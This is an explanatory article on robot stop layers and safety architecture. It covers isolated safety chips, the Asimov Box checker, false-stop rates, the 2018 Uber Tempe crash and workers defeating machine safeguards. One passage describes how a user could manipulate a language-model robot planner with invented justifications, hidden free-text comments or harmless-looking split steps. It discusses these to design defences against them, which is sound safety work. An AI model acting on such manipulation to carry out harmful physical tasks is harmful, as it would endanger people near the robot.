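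Both computers get the robot's position and speed from its own controller. If that controller reports that the arm is moving slowly when it is moving fast, both will calculate the same distance, which is too short. Wagner and colleagues used sensors in the wheel hubs to fix the equivalent problem on their vehicle, and separate sensors on an arm's joints could do the same.

### One chip for both jobs

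A warehouse cell has room for separate servers for the planner and the stop layer, but a humanoid has to carry its computers. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, point out that separate computing platforms are a poor fit for machines with tight limits on size, weight and power. They put both sides on one chip and separated them with a hypervisor, a small program beneath the operating systems that controls which hardware each may use.

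The neural network ran under Linux on the untrusted side. The other side handled the sensors, the motors, the safety monitor and a simple backup controller. Both sides still competed for fast temporary memory and for the connection to main memory, so the hypervisor reserved a share of each. The monitor could treat a late answer from the neural network like a wrong one and switch to the backup. The team tested the design on a small rover and on a spinning pendulum that falls over without constant correction, with no people involved in either test. It reports that the backup prevented faults caused by the neural network.

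NVIDIA's IGX Thor, with the Halos safety software launched for robots in June 2026, uses more hardware separation. According to NVIDIA, part of the chip is a "safety island" with its own power, clocks, and inputs and outputs, physically isolated from the main computing area. A hypervisor can also split the main area into a Linux section for AI and a section for safety functions under QNX, an operating system with a long record in certified products. A separate safety microcontroller can receive error reports from the chip. The island is "capable" of SIL 3, meaning a manufacturer could use it in a function of that grade, but the robot's complete safety function needs its own assessment.

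This arrangement can prevent many software faults from spreading. If the planner crashes, fills its memory or gets stuck in a loop, the island can keep running because it doesn't need the planner's processor or clock. Hardware firewalls keep one part of the chip from writing to another.

A chip can't protect against every fault that affects the whole chip. Severe overheating, a cracked circuit board or a failure in the module's power supply may disable both sides, as could a design error in a component that both use. The chip's temperature, voltage and clock monitors may detect some of these faults in time to stop the robot, but they may also fail with the chip. If the separate microcontroller removes the drives' run signal whenever the main chip stops responding, the robot stops even if the whole chip fails. NXP also recommends separating action from monitoring so that safety doesn't depend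 on one component. It has a commercial interest, since it sells such processors and is a partner in Halos, but the engineering argument is sound. On a humanoid, the stop would also need working balance control, which may run on the failed chip.

### When the island depends on the cameras

A safety island can be electrically isolated and still depend on uncertain information. NVIDIA's Outside-In Safety Blueprint, a design that developers can adapt, uses cameras on a building's walls. AI software detects people and vehicles in the images and reports events such as "person entered the loading area". A program on the safety island acts on these events and can stop or slow a robot, or temporarily mute the robot's own safety functions.

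NVIDIA's example is a driverless forklift loading a trailer. The forklift's sensors wrongly register the cargo and trailer walls as obstacles, so it crawls or stops. When the wall cameras show that the forklift is inside the trailer and no worker is in the loading area, the island mutes the onboard safety system. It turns the system back on when someone enters.

If the AI fails to detect that person, the forklift's onboard protection stays off, and the island's isolation doesn't help because the island is correctly processing a false report. A second program checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and unfamiliar images, and turns the onboard protection back on when it finds them. It can still miss cases where the image is clear and the AI is confident but wrong.

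The blueprint discards events that arrive too late, whereas the system in the Veo patent stops the robot. If a discarded event reported a worker's arrival, the forklift may continue with its protection muted. Developers can customise this logic, and it is safer to restore the onboard protection whenever an event is late.

| | Safety Monitor | Veo patent | IGX Thor with wall cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
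| Sensing | Own wheel sensors, checked against the vehicle's | Own depth cameras, shared by both computers | Cameras separate from the robot's |
| Computing | Separate program and watchdog | Two computers and a safety processor | Safety island on the same chip as the AI |
| Power | Largely separate for the two speed sensors | Safety processor monitors power levels | Own supply for the island |
| Path to the motors | Dedicated brake circuit | Safety signals to the robot's controller | Island's own outputs |
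| Information | Speed limit from the shared console | Robot's position from its own controller | Events from AI perception |

### What may pass between the two sides

NVIDIA's Amit Goel told the Wall Street Journal, in the report carried by Mint, that "the safety brain and the functional brain need to talk to each other often." His practical reason is that a stop layer with more context can let the robot continue where a simpler one would have to stop it. But each message from the planner's side may carry the planner's mistakes into the stop layer.

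Messages from the stop layer to the planner are much less risky than messages the other way. In the design by Bansal and colleagues, the safety layer can send the planner its reason for rejecting an action, such as an obstacle at a certain position. The planner then proposes another action, which the layer also checks. If that action is unsafe too, the layer overrides the planner and carries out its own safe action. They prove that the result is always safe if the check is correct and a safe action is always available. On a moving robot, though, the layer must keep its fallback ready while it waits, because the time for a safe stop may run out before the planner responds.

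Safety standards normally forbid the stop layer from using unverified machine learning output. Bansal and colleagues trace how faults spread to determine when an exception would be harmless. Their safety layer uses laser ranging to guard against obstacles that the learned detector misses.

- The layer may use a learned function that neither feeds into that detector nor depends on it. Their example is lane detection, which lets the car ignore an obstacle in another lane.
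- The layer may not use a function that feeds into the detector, such as a shared step that prepares the sensor data. A fault there could blind the detector and the layer together, which is a common-cause failure.

Even the permitted kind of sharing has a cost. Suppose that both lane detection and obstacle detection are faulty. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane fault causes a system failure directly, f₂ the probability that the obstacle fault does so when nothing stops it, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault misleads the safety layer. Without sharing, the probability of failure is f₁. With sharing, it is

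f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃

If f₁ is 0.1 and the other two are 0.5, the probability rises from 10% to 32.5%. Without a safety layer, it would be 55%. Bansal and colleagues consider the increase acceptable because their guarantee never covered two simultaneous faults and a car with faulty lane detection is dangerous anyway.

That reasoning is less convincing when the two functions have a common source. In the simulation, one learned driving model supplies both, using the same camera and laser data. Even if neither output depends on the other, glare or an unfamiliar scene could spoil both at once. A robot designer who wanted to use the planner's map of the aisles to ignore people in the next aisle would first have to rule out shared causes of failure like these.

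### A checker that never receives the request

When a planner takes instructions in ordinary language, the user's words are another influence it may share with its checker. A user who persuades the planner that a harmful act is justified may persuade the checker with the same story, if the checker also reads it. Glaser, Bodrova and Silver (2026), in *Concept and Prototype of an “Asimov Box” for Safeguarding Robots*, propose withholding the story from the checker.

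The Asimov Box, a design from Princeton University, borrows from nuclear arms control. To confirm that an object is a warhead, inspectors use two-sided measuring equipment for which they and the host country supply complementary parts. In the Asimov Box, the first side contains the robot's language model, which receives the user's request and generates a sequence of commands to fulfil it. The commands go to the second side through a one-way connection. The second side, which never receives the request, checks the commands against its rules, sometimes amends them, and passes them to the motors.

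The team demonstrated the checking procedure, called KnowDanger, with Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. The request was to put "the metal cube" in a shipping container, and the scene included an aluminium cube, a uranium cube, a scale and a Geiger counter. The procedure sorts each plan into one of three outcomes:

- If the plan is safe and the checker is certain, the robot carries it out.
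- If the checker is uncertain, it selects a physical test, has the robot perform it and checks the plan again with the new measurement.
- If the plan is unsafe or the checker can't verify it, the checker drops it silently.

To measure certainty, KnowDanger uses a statistical method that produces a set of possible answers with a stated chance, such as 90%, of containing the right one. If several answers remain, it consults a knowledge base to see which are reasonable. A test is worthwhile only if the chance that it will change the decision, multiplied by what is at stake, outweighs the downsides of running it. Weighing would be a good first test here because an aluminium cube with five-centimetre sides weighs about 0.34 kilograms and a uranium cube of that size about 2.4. But a tungsten cube weighs almost the same as the uranium one, so the robot would still need the Geiger counter to tell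 them apart.

The Asimov Box is designed to prevent misuse, such as using a civilian robot to handle dangerous material, not collisions with people. Nothing in the demonstration tracks a person or calculates a stopping distance. If someone walked in front of Spot while it carried the aluminium cube, the plan would remain approved. The box resembles the broader checker that can refuse a task before it begins, and it would need a separate stop layer beneath it, especially because its physical tests make the robot move.

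There is a strong argument for withholding the user's request from the checker, because language models are prone to accept invented justifications and a user can't persuade a checker that receives nothing the user says. The separation must be strict, however. If the command sequence can contain free text, a manipulated planner could pass on the user's story as a comment, so a fixed list of commands with numerical values would be safer. A checker with a camera could also read a message on a sign. And a user could split a harmful task into steps that each look harmless, so the checker must examine the whole sequence and remember earlier sequences.

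The main objection is that the same movement can be a rescue or an assault. A robot pushing hard on the chest of someone lying on the floor may be giving CPR or attacking them. A robot pulling a person by the arm may be getting her out of a fire or forcing her from her home. A stop layer that has no information about the robot's reason for moving has to allow both or block both.

A checker with its own sensors could supply some of the missing context, for example by detecting smoke or establishing that the person on the floor has no pulse. It couldn't measure consent, which often separates care from violence, as when a robot lifts a patient out of bed. For such cases, a hospital could give the checker a list of permitted procedures through a locked switch that neither the planner nor the patient's visitors can operate.

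The objection is weaker for a stop layer that only prevents harmful contact. A worker about to be hit by a moving arm needs the arm to stop whatever the planner's reason for moving it, and in a factory the layer will rarely block a rescue. The objection is serious for robots whose job is to handle people, because whether their contact is harmful often depends on the planner's reason, which is withheld from the layer.

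## False stops and stop layers that are switched off

A stop layer with separate sensors, processors and power supplies still gives no protection while it is switched off. People have a reason to switch it off if it keeps halting the robot when nobody is in danger, and even a tiny error rate produces many such false stops.

Suppose a sensor takes 30 readings a second and one reading in a million is a false alarm. The sensor takes 108,000 readings an hour, so the robot stops needlessly about once every 9 hours, or about 430 times over a working year of 4,000 hours. If someone needs five minutes each time to walk over, check the area and restart the robot, the robot loses 36 hours a year. At a site with 100 such robots, a false stop occurs about every five and a half minutes, so one person would spend nearly all their time restarting robots.

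### Three alarms in a row

One way to reduce false stops is to stop the robot only after three consecutive alarms. If the false alarms are independent, three in a row would occur about once in a billion years of continuous running.

The remedy delays every real stop by two readings, or about 67 milliseconds. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about 11 centimetres, and an arm moving at one metre per second covers almost 7. In the worked example for the separation formula, the protective separation distance grows from 1.19 to 1.36 metres, so the robot must stop for people farther away.

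The delay is much longer for a person who is hard to detect. If a half-hidden worker registers in only half of the readings, at random, the first detection takes two readings on average, but three in a row take 14. That is nearly half a second, in which she walks 75 centimetres.

Real errors also tend to persist. Sunlight on a polished floor or packing film hanging in front of the lens can produce the same false alarm for seconds at a time. If one false alarm in ten has a cause that lasts for at least three readings, the robot still stops needlessly about every 93 hours. To avoid stopping for a one-second reflection, the layer would have to wait for more than 30 readings, and a walking person covers 1.6 metres in that second.

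### The Uber crash in Tempe

Uber built a one-second wait of this kind into its self-driving test cars. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars, a modified Volvo XC90, killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. An Uber employee was in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The timeline comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

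| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the woman; the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Laser ranging registers an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | about 45 | The classification switches repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, first as stationary, then as travelling along the next lane |
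| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible, and the one-second wait begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The wait ends; the software sounds an alert and starts to slow the car gently |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The operator hit the brakes 0.7 seconds after the impact.

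The software had detected the woman early enough but failed to predict her path. Whenever it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it treated a person walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

The one-second wait applied whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or changing the car's deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. Uber told the investigators it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. During the wait, the software could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over, but the car didn't warn her that the wait had begun. If the hazard remained, the car braked hard only when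 it could still avoid the collision within those limits, not merely to make the collision less severe.

Both the wait and the other limits contributed to the death. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the wait began. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from that moment would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to less than 20. However, with the limit on how fast braking could build up, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach that level and would still have hit her at about 35 mph.

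False stops on a road can hurt people as well as waste time. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not report how many of these followed needless braking. It accepts that a short wait may be technically reasonable in an experimental system, but only with other protection to compensate.

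### The system that was switched off

The Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking could detect pedestrians and cyclists and brake without the driver's consent, so it was close to a stop layer for Uber's software. But Uber and Volvo had arranged for it to switch off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving.

The reasons were conflicts between the two companies' systems, not false stops. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals. The brake module also had no rule for which command to follow if both systems sent braking commands. By the time Uber resumed testing, nine months after the crash, it had moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which commands took priority.

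Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. The system began braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. In 17 variations, the car slowed enough to give her time to get clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in a good result and assumed the sensors worked perfectly, and the car was travelling right at the system's 43 mph limit for pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got a similar result on a test track with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

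With the factory system off, the operator was the last protection. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she was looking down for most of the final six seconds. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one.

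### Why workers defeat safeguards

In factories, the people who disable a safeguard are often the ones it protects. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues surveyed about a thousand people and examined about 200 machines in detail for *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006), a study for the German accident insurers. Respondents estimated that just under 37% of protective devices on metalworking machines were out of action, permanently or for certain tasks, according to the full German text from DGUV.

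Workers defeated safeguards mainly to save time. About 43% of the answers mentioned faster work, time pressure or higher output. Machine operators also wanted a better view of the process. On about 30 to 40% of the machines where workers had defeated a safeguard for automatic running or setting up, they had no safe way to do the job with the safeguard working. When workers disabled a safeguard for a particular task, they left it disabled during automatic running in more than two thirds of cases.

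Operators also thought the practice was fairly harmless. On a scale from 1 to 6, they rated the danger at 2.5 on average, while safety inspectors and specialists rated it at 4.2. According to DGUV, this is because people who do something risky many times without an accident come to regard it as safe.

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a newer survey, run from 2020 to 2022, of 839 people, mostly safety professionals. They estimated that 27.2% of machines have defeated safeguards, 10% permanently and 17.2% temporarily. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier figure of 37%, which covered devices in metalworking rather than machines in all industries. For wood and metal companies alone, the newer figure is 39.6%.

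The most common occasions were clearing faults (63% of respondents), setting up (52%) and repairs (51%). Half of the respondents knew of a case where a superior was aware of the practice. Accidents had resulted at 36.8% of companies whose managers tolerated it, compared with 17.9% of other companies. *How to design machine guards to deter defeating of interlocks* describes similar findings from a small British study of computer-controlled machine tools, where managers often ignored the practice.

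Nobody has a reliable count of the injuries. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) gives an estimate of about 10,000 a year in Germany, some of them fatal. DGUV (2021) attributes more than a quarter of machine accidents to defeated safeguards, but this too is expert opinion. The 2006 study found that the insurers' accident statistics did not record such cases separately.

### A less sensitive layer that stays on

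These figures support an argument for making stop layers less cautious. A layer's protection is the share of dangerous situations it catches when active, multiplied by the share of time it is active. Suppose one layer catches 99.9% of dangerous situations, but its false stops annoy the staff, so they switch it off 30% of the time. It then prevents about 70% of the injuries it was built to prevent. A layer that catches only 98% but stays on 95% of the time prevents 93%.

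By the same reasoning, switching a stop layer off for one eight-hour shift a year can remove as much protection as its hidden faults do. Take a layer at the weak end of reliability grade PL d, with one dangerous failure in a million hours, and suppose technicians find such failures only at a yearly check. In a 4,000-hour year, hidden faults disable the layer for about 0.2% of the time on average, or eight hours.

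The German surveys provide some evidence that workers are more likely to defeat safeguards that hinder them. In the newer survey, 14.9% of respondents reported that workers frequently or permanently defeated light barriers and similar devices, compared with 45.4% for movable guards such as interlocked doors. DGUV attributes the difference to people finding light barriers less of a hindrance. But workers mostly gave slow work and poor visibility as their reasons, not false stops, so the surveys don't show how many false stops people will tolerate before they disable a stop layer.

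The multiplication is also valid only if dangerous situations are as common when the layer is on as when it is off. The surveys suggest they are more common when it is off, because workers disable safeguards to clear faults and make repairs, which is when they have their hands in the machine. If a layer is on 90% of the time but half of all dangerous situations occur in the other 10%, it can prevent at most half of the injuries. Its protection depends on the share of dangerous situations in which it is active, which hardly anyone measures.

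Averages can also hide who loses protection. If a designer reduces false stops by ignoring low objects, the 2% of situations that the layer misses may all involve people kneeling or lying on the floor. A maintenance worker who kneels beside the robot every day would then have almost no protection.

### Reducing false stops instead

Many safety engineers would say that designers should keep the stop layer sensitive and make false stops rarer or less disruptive, so that operators leave it switched on.

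**Slowing before stopping** works particularly well against brief errors. The layer can start braking at the first alarm and let the arm speed up again unless the next two readings confirm the alarm. In the worked example, a brief false alarm would slow the arm from 1.0 to 0.78 metres per second and delay it by about 15 milliseconds. If the alarm is real, the arm has been braking from the start, so the protective separation distance stays at 1.19 metres. The method doesn't help when a false alarm persists. It also suits a fixed arm better than a walking robot, which may lose its balance if it brakes abruptly.

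Uber's software could have used the same idea by braking while it checked the hazard during the one-second wait, but each false alarm would then have increased the risk of a rear-end collision.

**Restarting automatically** reduces the downtime from persistent errors. If the robot resumes two seconds after the alarm clears, 430 false stops take up about a quarter of an hour a year instead of 36 hours. But this is safe only if the sensors cover the whole danger zone, which a light curtain alone does not.

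**Better sensing** can reduce false alarms without missing more people. In the newer German survey, 72.4% of respondents chose intelligent safeguards as a remedy, a category that includes cameras able to distinguish people from machinery. These cameras have to recognise people rather than just detect presence, which introduces extra errors. Requiring two sensors to agree before a stop would be a poor substitute, because a miss by either one prevents the stop. If each independently misses one person in 1,000, the pair misses about one in 500.

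Uber's experience after the crash gives this approach some support. The company removed the wait, allowed braking to build up four times as fast and kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. In its own simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but that report covers driving at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop near its offices, so it doesn't show that the software would have had few false alarms at 45 mph.

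These measures should come before any cut in sensitivity, and slowing an arm before stopping it is so easy that there is little reason to leave it out. The trade-off remains, though, because every detector still needs a threshold for how much evidence triggers a stop.

They also don't address the most common reason people defeat safeguards, which is that safeguards can prevent necessary work. When a technician reaches into a cell to find a fault and the robot stops, the stop is correct because she is in danger, but she may need to watch the robot move to find the fault. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) therefore emphasizes what users need, since many machines offer no safe way to set them up or trace a fault. A robot could have a service mode in which it moves slowly, and only while the technician holds down a switch. The designer can also limit the robot to slow movement whenever the stop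 layer is switched off.
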